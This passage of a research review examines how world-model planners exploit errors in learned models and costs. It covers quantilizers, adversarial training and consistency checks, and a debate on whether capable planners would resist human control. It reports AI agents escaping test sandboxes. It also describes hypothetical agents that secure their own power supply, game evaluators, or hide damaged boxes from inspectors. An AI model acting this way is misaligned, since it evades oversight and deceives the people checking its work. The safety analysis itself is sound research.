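The proof also assumes that $h$ is never negative, so hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms. Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other has an unmeasured harm of 999. The base distribution's average harm is zero, but a 0.001-quantilizer might choose the harmful plan every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.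 If the hidden losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution.

Harm that builds up over many steps is a more practical problem. Suppose one in ten of the operator's moves shifts a cup a centimeter closer to the edge of a table, and a faulty model gives those moves the highest scores. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one move at a time will make such a move every time, and after 20 moves the cup falls. The operator would make 20 of these moves in a row about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so making each move ten times as likely has made the fall $10^{20}$ times as likely.

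The planner could instead quantilize over complete 20-move plans, which brings the limit back down to ten. But if the agent replans, harm can build up from one plan to the next in the same way. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how much a guarantee can weaken when an agent has to keep moving. For example, an agent might choose among 100 places with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, except that one place has a broken sensor that shows a high reward when the true reward is 0. An agent that picks at random among the ten places showing at least 0.9, and stays there, earns at least 0.81 on average. A maximizer might pick the place with the broken sensor and earn nothing. If the agent can only pass through the places with high rewards, the guarantee may be far lower, though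 it still rules out a total loss.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to many-step problems by choosing a whole policy and treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward function. It covers problems with a finite number of states, which are much simpler than planning from camera images.

### The cost of staying close to the data

The inequality that limits harm also limits success: if a plan drawn from the base distribution solves the task with probability $p$, a quantilizer solves it with probability at most $p/q$. Suppose the base distribution solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and breaks a glass once in 100,000. With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer might succeed every time, and it would break a glass at most 1% of the time. If the base distribution solves the task only once in 100,000 attempts, reliable success requires $q = 0.00001$, which raises the limit on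 broken glasses to 100%. If the base distribution never solves the task, the quantilizer can't solve it at any value of $q$.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base distribution learned from human behavior and concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than that model to the extent that it is more powerful. The guarantee does weaken as power increases, but the actual harm depends on which plans score well. If glass-breaking plans score no better than others, glasses break at the base rate however small $q$ is, while success can still rise. More power does require more computation, since $q = 0.001$ takes at least 1,000 draws per decision.

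Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. Each quantilizer imitated only the top-scoring share of recorded human play. In one task, the score rewarded a one-legged hopper for leaning forward, but the real aim was to hop forward without falling. In another, a car had to get out of a valley, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

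Agents that maximized the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and on pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples of the base distribution and reproduced the top share imperfectly. The top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38 games, which is very little training data.

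These tests used faulty scores and policies but no planner. Carey notes that other researchers independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model, but that they did not analyze in much detail why it worked.

A restriction can also prevent an agent from collecting the data it needs to improve. When Boney and colleagues let an agent learn the two-legged runner task from scratch, retraining its model after every episode, the autoencoder penalty helped it run well within a few episodes. But the agent stopped improving after about ten episodes and never matched the long-run performance of PETS, the ensemble planner without such a penalty. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration, because the penalty discouraged the unfamiliar movements from which the model could have learned. The same penalty improved CEM's results when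 they added it to models that PETS had already trained for 300 episodes.

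## Tests of adversarial training, consistency checks and replanning

Restricting a planner to familiar plans leaves the world model's errors in place. Researchers have also tried training the model further to remove these errors, penalizing plans whose forecasts don't fit their actions, and letting the agent replan after acting.

### Two ways to retrain the world model

Two suspected causes of failure in gradient-based planning are unfamiliar states and a rugged cost surface. Agrawal and colleagues designed a training method to address each and applied both methods to DINO-WM.

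*Online world modeling* addresses gaps in the data:

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory as the start and the goal.
2. Use gradient-based planning with the current model to find actions that should lead from one to the other.
3. Carry out those actions in the simulator and encode the images that result.
4. Add the actions and the real latent states to a new training set, and train the model on it to predict next states.

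The model therefore learns what really happens when an agent follows the plans that gradient descent favors.

*Adversarial world modeling* addresses the rugged cost and needs no simulator. It starts from one recorded step, with latent state $z_t$, action $a_t$ and next state $z_{t+1}$:

1. Shift every number in the state and the action by a small random amount.
2. Move each number in the direction that increases the model's prediction error, and cut back any shift that exceeds a fixed limit.
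3. Train the model to predict the original next state from the shifted state and action.

The second step is the gradient-sign step that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool image classifiers. If $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ are the limits on each number's shift, the training approximately solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\;|\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a} \big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

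This teaches the model something slightly false, because a slightly different action usually does lead to a slightly different state, but it also reduces what a planner can gain from tiny changes to a plan. The state shifts have to stay small. On the Wall task, success could fall sharply when the limit on them was half the data's ordinary spread or more.

The table gives success rates in percent. The first three columns of results use gradient-based planning, and the last uses the cross-entropy method (CEM).

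| Task | Original model | Retrained on its own plans | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Each figure comes from only 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, adversarial training let gradient-based planning match or outperform CEM on all four tasks, in about a tenth of the planning time.

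These agents replanned ten times. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues also tested single plans. Adversarial training raised their success rate from 54% to 82% on PushT, from 24% to 70% on PointMaze and from 10% to 34% on Wall. About two thirds of single plans on Wall still failed, so the agent needed replanning to approach 96%.

### Whether more data would be enough

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories did not shrink the gap between the model and the simulator or smooth the predicted cost. Agrawal and colleagues infer from this that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient-based planning work.

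That conclusion is broad for such a small test. The test used one training pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories per task, and this still raised success on PointMaze by 20 points. The result is evidence against one way of extending the data's coverage, for one kind of planner.

Tian and colleagues got a much larger improvement by correcting the position labels in the Wall data, without smoothing the model or adding trajectories. Correcting the labels with the simulator raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82. Reading the positions off the images instead, which requires no simulator, raised it to 0.85.

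The two findings are compatible because Agrawal and colleagues changed which situations the data covered, while Tian and colleagues corrected the labels. Training on more recordings with the same labelling error would not have fixed the model's mistake. The planners also differ, and gradient descent might still get stuck on a rugged cost surface even with correct labels. Agrawal and colleagues used the same public Wall recordings, so their original model was probably trained on mislabelled data too, which makes their Wall results harder to interpret.

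### Training on the actions a model wrongly prefers

A recorded step can also show whether a model ranks actions correctly. If the goal is the state that followed, the recorded action is known to reach it, so a model that rates a nearby action as better is probably overrating that action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports nearby actions that the model rated above the recorded one on all four of its tasks. In the simulator, these actions led to states that were, on average, some distance from the recorded state.

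Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. Let $E(a)$ be the squared distance between the state the model predicts after action $a$ and the state in the recording. For each recorded action $a_i$ in a batch of $B$, one gradient step finds a nearby alternative $\hat a_i$ with a lower predicted error. The penalty is

$$\Big[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(E(a_i)-E(\hat a_i)\big)\Big]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero. Training therefore pays a penalty only when the alternatives look better on average than the actions that really led to the recorded states. Adversarial training searches for changes that make the prediction worse. This method searches for changes that make another action look better, as a planner does.

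With a single plan, LeWorldModel gained only 0.4 to 3 percentage points on the four standard tasks, while repeated runs of the same planner typically varied by 1 to 3 points. The largest gain was on a strict version of TwoRoom that doesn't allow the agent to cut through the wall, where the success rate of a related model, trained to recover actions from latent states, rose from 25.8% to 67.2%.

Wang and colleagues adopted the strict tests from other researchers because some of the ordinary problems are too easy. Random actions solved 43% of the ordinary Cube problems and 30% of the ordinary TwoRoom problems, compared with 5% and 2% of the strict ones. Many of the successes that other studies report on these tasks may therefore come from problems that hardly needed a planner.

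Researchers can also use the method to choose what data to collect. Wang and colleagues started with 5% of the recordings for Reacher and Cube. They carried out actions that the model wrongly ranked above better ones, errors that a planner would exploit, and added the real outcomes to the training data. CEM then succeeded more often than it did after they added the same number of random variations from the same states.

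### Blocking gradients through predicted states

An ordinary gradient planner computes each state from the actions before it. GRASP, a planner from Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, instead treats the states between start and goal as quantities that it can adjust directly. It penalizes any state that doesn't follow from the one before:

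$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|F(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the world model and $T$ the length of the plan. A computer can then evaluate all steps in parallel, and long plans become easier to optimize.

But this freedom also gives the optimizer many more variables it can use to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and followed the gradient with respect to the state. A tiny change to the state made the model predict arrival at the goal in one step, even with an action of zero. These changes resemble the small alterations that make a classifier mislabel an image.

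GRASP therefore holds each state constant when it calculates how the model's next prediction would change. If $\bar s_t$ is a state held constant in this way and $g$ is the goal, the planner minimizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2+\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|F(\bar s_t,a_t)-g\|^2.$$

GRASP can still move a state towards what the model predicts for it, but it can't move the state to distort the next prediction. The second sum, weighted by $\gamma$, pulls every prediction towards the goal. Without it, the plan would settle wherever its current actions led. GRASP also adds random noise to the states, which helps it abandon routes that go straight through a wall.

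GRASP blocks gradients through predicted states, but Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable loss ignores these gradients, its minima cannot be exactly the trajectories that obey the model. To compensate, GRASP switches to ordinary gradient-based planning for 25 steps after every 100 of its own. Removing these ordinary steps reduced success on PushT with a horizon of 40 from 59.0% to 1.6%. The final plans therefore still depend on gradients through predicted states.

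In the same test, GRASP's success rate was 46.6% when it did not block the gradients. At a horizon of 50, GRASP solved 43.4% of the problems, compared with 37.6% for gradient descent and 30.2% for CEM. However, all these rates measure success under the learned world model, so a plan counts as a success whenever the model predicts that it reaches the goal, even if the prediction is wrong. The results therefore do not show how often the plans would work.

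### Reading the actions back from the forecast

The states that a world model predicts can be checked against the actions in the plan, whereas an adversarial image comes with nothing to compare it against. An *inverse dynamics* network infers the action between two successive states. Developers train it on real recordings and then apply it to the predicted states. If the plan contains a move of two units but the predicted states look like the result of a one-unit move, the prediction doesn't fit the plan.

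*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds this mismatch to the planning cost at every step. The researchers report better planning with four world models on six tasks, including handling soft objects and navigating by camera. The method also matched the original planner's accuracy with much less computation. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement between actions and states in planning, which raised success on two robot benchmarks without further training.

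Tian and colleagues adapted the idea to models that predict one state for each block of five moves. When an agent crosses an open room, its position at the end of a block depends only on the sum of the five moves, so a network can't recover the individual moves from the states before and after. On TwoRoom, a network that saw only those two states explained 96% of the variance in the sums but predicted individual moves no better than their average would.

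For example, suppose a block contains sideways moves of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the model correctly predicts a total shift of 5. A network that has to estimate each move will estimate the average, 1, so the squared errors add up to 6. In another plan, all five moves are 2, for a total of 10, but the model again predicts a shift of 5. The network makes the same estimates, and the squared errors add up to only 5, so the plan with the correct prediction gets the larger penalty. If the network estimates only the sum, the squared error is 0 for the correct prediction and 25 for the wrong one.

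The *round-trip check* therefore compares sums. Let $s(a_t)$ be the sum of the moves in block $t$, $g$ the inverse network and $H$ the number of blocks. The mismatch of a plan is

$$r=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\hat J+\beta\,\frac{\sigma_J}{\sigma_r}\,r$$

instead of the predicted cost $\hat J$ alone. Here $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch among the candidates in the current round. With $\beta=1$, a plan whose mismatch is one standard deviation above another's must have a predicted cost more than one standard deviation lower to beat it. Tian and colleagues chose $\beta$ from four values using about 50 separate problems per task. The inverse network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

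A planner only compares candidates for the same problem, so the check doesn't have to recognize every bad plan. An overrated plan's mismatch only has to exceed a better candidate's by enough to cancel its undeserved advantage in predicted cost.

### Where the round-trip check helps

The table shows success rates with a single plan. Its rows are sorted by adversarial rate, from highest to zero. This rate measures how often a planner abandoned a working plan.

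| Task | Planner and world model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWorldModel | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWorldModel | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
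| PushT | CEM with LeWorldModel | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWorldModel | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All of the first seven planners improved, five of them statistically significantly. None of the other six improved significantly, and five of those did worse. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing a planner first and leaving it unchanged if it rarely loses working plans. The gain on Reacher was small, perhaps because the effects of torques on the arm's joints don't simply add up over a block.

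Inferring the sum of the moves worked better than inferring each move. Tian and colleagues also gave CEM a check that inferred individual moves, as ACID does, using the same kind of network and the same data. This check succeeded at a rate of 0.64 on Wall and 0.71 on Cube, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for the round-trip check. On Wall, the round-trip check also did better than action clipping (0.52) and an ensemble penalty (0.61).

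The check's strong performance on Wall is somewhat surprising, because the inverse network learned from the same mislabelled recordings as the world model. In a plan that Tian and colleagues illustrate, the moves in each block added up to more than the inverse network could infer from the predicted states. The forecasts for oversized actions evidently didn't fit the pattern in the recordings. The check would miss a more consistent error. For example, if a world model halved every movement and the inverse network had learned the same relationship, the network would infer exactly the planned action, and the mismatch would be zero.

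The planner also searches for plans with a low mismatch, so it may eventually find overrated plans that still pass the check. On Wall, extending the search from 30 to 60 rounds lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65 with the check, and from 0.39 to 0.28 for CEM without it.

### Stopping the search early

A simpler remedy is to stop every search after a fixed number of rounds, chosen using separate problems. Tian and colleagues found that this raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.56 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cube, but did not improve it on TwoRoom. Early stopping needs no additional network and saves computation, but someone has to run trials first to find a good stopping point.

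If a planner could tell when to stop on each problem, its success rate on Wall would be 0.82, the same as with labels corrected in the simulator. But it can't tell this from the predicted cost.

On Cube, CEM had a working plan after at least one round for 152 of 200 problems, so perfect stopping would reach a success rate of only 0.76. The round-trip check reached 0.79, which means it led CEM to some working plans that the ordinary search did not have after any round.

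### Replanning after acting

Replanning often helps more than any change to the search. In the earlier tests by Agrawal and colleagues, which used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, replanning with the original model raised the success rate from 10% to 80% on Wall, from 24% to 68% on PointMaze and from 54% to 76% on PushT. With plain gradient descent and the adversarially trained model, however, replanning lowered success on Wall from 32% to 14%.

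Tian and colleagues compared CEM with and without the round-trip check when the agent could make a second plan.

| Task | One plan | Two plans | Two plans with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The Wall searches stopped after ten rounds, as in the released protocol, so the success rate for one plan is higher than the 0.39 for a full search. On Wall, the consistency check raised the success rate of the first plan from 0.54 to 0.66. A second plan then fixed most failures, and the check made almost no difference to the final result. On Cube, where a second plan helped less, the check added 11 points.

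The success of the first plan matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose each plan succeeds with probability $p$, does irreversible damage with probability $q$, and otherwise lets the agent try again. However many times the agent replans, its chance of eventually succeeding is at most

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.1, the limit is 83%, and extra attempts can't raise it. Halving $q$ to 0.05 raises the limit to 91%.

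Replanning can also fail when the mistake is harmless, because a new image corrects the starting point of the agent's next plan but not its model. If the model predicts that a robot can roll through a glass door, the robot may stop at the door and plan to roll through it again.

### When the cost function is wrong

These studies tested remedies for errors in prediction and search, not for a cost function that rewards the wrong outcome. The experimenters supplied a suitable goal and measured how well the agent reached it, or in GRASP's case how well the model's forecast did.

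Most of the remedies would probably do little about a wrong cost function. The robot that puts a cup on a shelf by dragging it across a row of glasses has a cost that depends only on the final image. If the world model predicts the movement correctly, adversarial training has no error to fix. The planned actions match the predicted states, so the round-trip check adds no penalty. When the robot replans, the camera shows the cup on the shelf and the cost is already low. Early stopping might help, since a shorter search also optimizes the wrong cost less, but only if short searches tend to miss the harmful plans.

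## Arguments about far more capable planners

The planners in these experiments cross rooms, push blocks and move simulated arms. When one exploits an error, a dot may end up on the wrong side of a wall. LeCun expects such designs to become much more capable. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through an architecture other than today's language models. Nobody has built a planner that capable, so the dispute over whether it would be dangerous rests on argument.

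### LeCun's case for control by design

What a language model learns is spread across billions of weights, and no developer can point to the part that holds its objective. LeCun's proposed agent instead has a separate cost module, where designers explicitly state the task and the guardrails. Learning can't alter the intrinsic cost, and when the agent plans, it can only output the actions that minimize the module's costs. LeCun concludes that the agent is controllable by design.

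This is partly right. If the agent chooses a bad plan, an engineer can list the terms of the plan's predicted cost, find the one that penalized the plan too little, and change its weight. Engineers have no such breakdown of why a language model produced a particular sentence.

But minimizing the cost only guarantees a low *predicted* cost, and LeCun's fast mode skips this step because its policy acts without evaluating any costs.

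LeCun doesn't claim that the first version will be faultless. Digital Watch reports that he compared AI to airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. He made the comparison again in Seoul on October 12, 2026, when he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (Park 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so a system able to rule humanity could not suddenly appear.

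Two weeks earlier, LeCun had applied the same outlook to a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, including a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said.

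If LeCun is right about that, the agents' instructions didn't rule out the break-in, and the sandbox was the only safeguard against it. Better sandboxes would help, but the objective would still be incomplete. Explicit objectives are supposed to close this gap between realized cost and intended outcome. However, the incidents are only loosely relevant to LeCun's own design, because OpenAI's agents run on language models.

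### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to powerful and even controllable AI. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

Some of the cost terms LeCun suggests make a robot harder to control. Suppose the cost rises as the robot's battery runs down. A planner that looks far enough ahead may predict that people will sometimes decline to recharge it. A plan in which the robot secures its own power supply would then have a lower predicted cost than one that depends on their cooperation. Terms for pain and curiosity have similar effects. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, in which many goals favor the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation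 and gaining resources.

Designers could remove these terms, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. An agent with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also has reason to gain resources. LeCun's proposal includes terms that should discourage this, such as one that penalizes human pain. Since the agent minimizes the sum of all its terms, these safeguards would have to outweigh the rest, and Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that they would.

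The rest of the argument concerns how anyone would build the terms for human welfare. A sensor can measure battery charge directly, but no sensor measures whether a person nearby is suffering, so designers would probably have to train a network to estimate it. LeCun's paper gives few details, and Byrnes offers a guess at how it might work:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions. These ask whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain.
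2. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, in which pain counts negatively.
3. The designers freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

Freezing the network satisfies LeCun's requirement that learning can't change the intrinsic cost. It also preserves every mistake the network has made.

The cost network will then have to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled. Similarly, the critic learned from past costs but will have to forecast the cost of plans that nobody has tried. A mistake in either might do little harm if the agent met such situations at random. But the planner searches for plans with unusually low predicted cost, and a plan's predicted cost can be low because the cost network or the critic is wrong about it.

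Byrnes illustrates this with an agent whose cost network assigns a low cost to films of happy people. If the agent can edit films, its search may find strange textures that lower the cost further, much as gradient search finds images that fool a classifier. His example for the critic is an agent that can invent new technology. Its possible plans include unprecedented changes to the world, with which the critic has no relevant experience, and the search will favor any plan for which the critic's forecast is far too optimistic.

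In a third example, the network makes no mistake. An agent keeps people strapped to beds and drugged until they are delirious and thank it constantly. They look joyful, praise the agent, and show no pain, so all five ratings are as good as they can be. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, though not necessarily this exact one, and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

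The steps are not equally well supported. Experiments on small systems have repeatedly shown that search exploits errors in learned scoring functions. Byrnes's claim that the welfare terms would have to be learned is plausible, though it depends on a guess about LeCun's intentions. The prediction that such an agent would try to escape human control also requires the agent to forecast how people will respond to its plans, over long periods and accurately enough to make resistance worthwhile. The latent planners tested so far look ahead a few dozen moves and have no model of people.

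Byrnes anticipates the reply that LeCun's 2022 paper is a sketch in which every module still needs work, and compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species. Byrnes argues that if that plan covered the species' attitude to humans in a few vague sentences, the right response would be to stop until someone had solved that part. Human kindness shows that suitable drives are possible in a brain, but nobody knows how to write them as code.

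*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, distinguishes a main system from the "helper" used to align it, and examines whether the main system has both the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper. The paper treats flaws in the helper as more worrying than flaws in the main system, since an aligned main system need not be dangerous even if outsiders can fool it. In LeCun's design, the cost network and critic act as the helper. The planner has an incentive to exploit them because it minimizes their output, and its ability to do so grows as its search and world model improve. The paper's risk ratings are subjective, but it assigns at least some risk of exploitation to every approach it rates.

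### Turner's argument against optimizing an evaluator

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a broader argument in 2022. It applies to any agent whose purpose is to find plans that some evaluator rates highly, whether the evaluator is a network, a formula or a person.

Suppose designers want diamonds, so they build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce and an agent that seeks the highest estimate. If the evaluator correctly estimates a million diamonds for one plan and wrongly estimates a million for another, the agent ranks the two equally. The agent prefers the second plan if it can exploit the evaluator's errors to get a higher estimate. Turner therefore argues that the agent is aimed at high estimates rather than diamonds, and that a more accurate evaluator would not be enough to fix this.

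The number of possible plans makes a safe evaluator hard to build. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. An evaluator that badly misjudged one plan in a trillion would still misjudge 100 million of them. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

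Turner doesn't object to planning itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to choose, but isn't searching all possible afternoons for the one that would produce the strongest feeling of "this sounds fun". That afternoon might involve a drug or a trick.

As an alternative, Turner proposes agents that value the intended thing directly, and illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. A child who cared only about her *judgment* that they were working hard would gain by deceiving her, while a child who cared about working hard would not. In Turner's story, the child who cares about working hard is chatting with friends about a video game before math class, predicts that the conversation will be distracting later, and walks away because distraction would mean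 less work.

The child in this story plans, but never searches for the plan that would score highest for hard work. Turner describes values as influences that training could build up through rewards and that become active in particular situations. Small flaws in those values, then, need not be disastrous. Someone with a strange urge that took over only at the sight of one particular QR code would probably live much the same life as anyone else. An agent whose values work this way would also have a reason to avoid plans that exploit its own mistakes, because they would not produce what it values.

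LeCun's planner is close to the design that Turner warns against, because it is built to minimize a cost. How close it is depends on how many plans it considers and where those plans come from.

### Replies from Shah, Christiano and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, agreed that a planner will select plans that its evaluator overrates but doubted that directly learned values would avoid the problem. People still have to instill those values, and they can get them slightly wrong. The mother might end up with a child who values *challenging* work, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse grades as a result. Or trainers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an agent for the plan that produced the pictures. The agent would then learn to value pictures and use all of its planning ability to make them.

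Shah argued that both designs involve the same selection pressure. If people want very good outcomes from an AI system, something has to select its plans very strongly, and a small error in the criterion used to select them can have large effects. Turner replied that the designs treat errors differently, because one seeks them out and the other tries to avoid them. Shah answered that an agent can avoid only the errors it recognizes. An agent that values pictures of diamonds, for example, would not recognize a plan to make more pictures as a mistake.

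Earlier experiments give Shah some support. In two of them, a policy that did no search at run time had been trained against a faulty world model. One policy learned to stop the model's simulated monsters from firing, and the other could barely drive. Moving the optimization from run time into training therefore didn't remove the pressure to exploit the model's errors. These experiments aren't a fair test of Turner's proposal, though, because both policies trained inside a learned model, whereas Turner has in mind rewarding an agent for what it really does.

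By the end of their exchange, Turner and Shah disagreed mainly about difficulty. Turner thought it would be extremely hard to get good results from an agent that optimizes an evaluator, and moderately hard to hard to get them from an agent with directly learned values. Turner guessed that Shah would call the first task just hard.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected on practical grounds that planning against an objective is useful, that people will probably do it, and that no known safe substitute works as well. Advising developers not to build such systems helps only if planning proves ineffective or everyone takes the advice. Otherwise, someone has to work out how to plan safely. Christiano thought the closest thing to a solution was to keep planning but choose an objective that gives the system no reason to disempower people.

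Christiano also questioned whether fooling an evaluator is dangerous. If the evaluator is a network inside the agent that rates imagined plans, a search may well find a plan that it overrates. But the error does not in itself make the plan harmful, and Christiano saw no connection between such errors and how open-ended the agent's task is. Turner replied that open-ended tasks allow more kinds of situation and many more plans, which makes it harder to build a reliable evaluator for them. This reply better explains why errors would be more common than why they would be harmful.

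Byrnes criticized LeCun's design but also thought Turner had drawn the line in the wrong place. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an agent to value diamonds directly, but the agent's concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The agent may then find a plan that seems brilliant by its own concept but that the programmer would see as exploiting a loophole. Byrnes argued that the agent and the programmer are still in conflict, but that this is easy to overlook when the description leaves out the programmer.

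Byrnes suggested that Turner was really objecting to *simple*, unchanging evaluators that consider only consequences and are applied to an enormous range of plans. An evaluator that combined a billion learned patterns could lose a few without much effect. It could also flag a plan as suspicious, regardless of its predicted results. Turner later attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing and revised one of the essays.

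This exchange exposes a difficulty for LeCun, who wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behavior. If the cost is fixed, training can't correct it when plans exploit its errors. The critic is trainable, but it is trained to predict the intrinsic cost, so a more accurate critic reproduces that cost's mistakes more closely.

Choosing plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely, protects against small rating errors but not large ones. One reader of Turner's essay argued that a sensible agent would choose this way, with odds that rise exponentially with a plan's rating, as MPPI's weights do, because always taking the highest-rated plan under uncertainty selects for noise. Another reader replied that this changes little when the ratings are far apart. With MPPI's formula and $\lambda = 1$, a plan whose predicted cost is 10 units lower than its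 only rival's gets 99.995% of the weight.

### How capability affects the two gaps

The experiments mostly measured the gap between predicted and realized cost. A plan that exploits an error in the world model usually just fails, because the predicted outcome doesn't happen and the actual outcome has no particular connection to the goal. This fits Christiano's point that a plan can exploit an evaluator's errors without being dangerous. Such a failure can still do damage when the equipment is powerful. On the simulated chemical reactor, for example, an optimized plan exceeded the pressure limit.

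Better world models should make these failures rarer and guardrails more effective, since a guardrail can only penalize a collision the model predicts. But a more capable planner will probably also search more. If a better model badly overrates only one plan in 100,000, a search through 9,000 independent plans has about a 9% chance of finding one, while a search through 900,000 is almost certain to. Whether capability reduces these failures depends on whether models improve faster than searches grow, and on how far the new plans are from the training data.

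When a plan exploits an error in the cost function rather than in the world model, everything happens as the model predicted and the realized cost is low, but the result is not what the designers wanted. A more accurate world model makes such plans more effective.

They can also change which plan the agent chooses. Take a warehouse robot whose cost counts the damaged boxes that inspectors record. The intended plan, careful packing, takes five steps and ends with a cost of 3. A loophole, hiding the damaged boxes from the inspectors, takes 20 steps and ends with a cost of 1. If any step goes wrong, the cost is 10. With a probability $r$ that each step works, the expected costs are

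$$10 - 7r^5 \quad\text{for careful packing and}\quad 10 - 9r^{20} \quad\text{for hiding the boxes.}$$

| Chance that each step works | Expected cost of careful packing | Expected cost of hiding damage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A planner that takes these chances into account packs carefully until the steps are about 98.3% reliable, and above that it hides the damage, even though its cost function hasn't changed. A designer who tested the robot at 90% reliability would see good behavior, and the robot would start hiding damage only after it became more skilled.

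The example depends on the loophole being harder to carry out than the intended plan. When the loophole is easier, a weak agent will find it first and the designers will see it early, as Carey did when agents learned to trap the ball and collect pinball points forever. LeCun's confidence in gradual progress is best justified for these easier loopholes.

Measured failure rates don't transfer directly to stronger agents. A latent planner that abandons half of its working plans shows that search can exploit errors that ordinary validation misses. It doesn't show that a much better planner would be dangerous, because its failures come mainly from the gap between predicted and realized cost, which better models could narrow. A planner with no such failures could still be unsafe, because the test doesn't measure the gap between realized cost and intended outcome.

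### Feedback, limited search and hard limits

Replanning from new observations corrects an agent's forecasts but not its cost function. The warehouse robot that has hidden its damaged boxes observes a low cost, so it has no reason to change anything.

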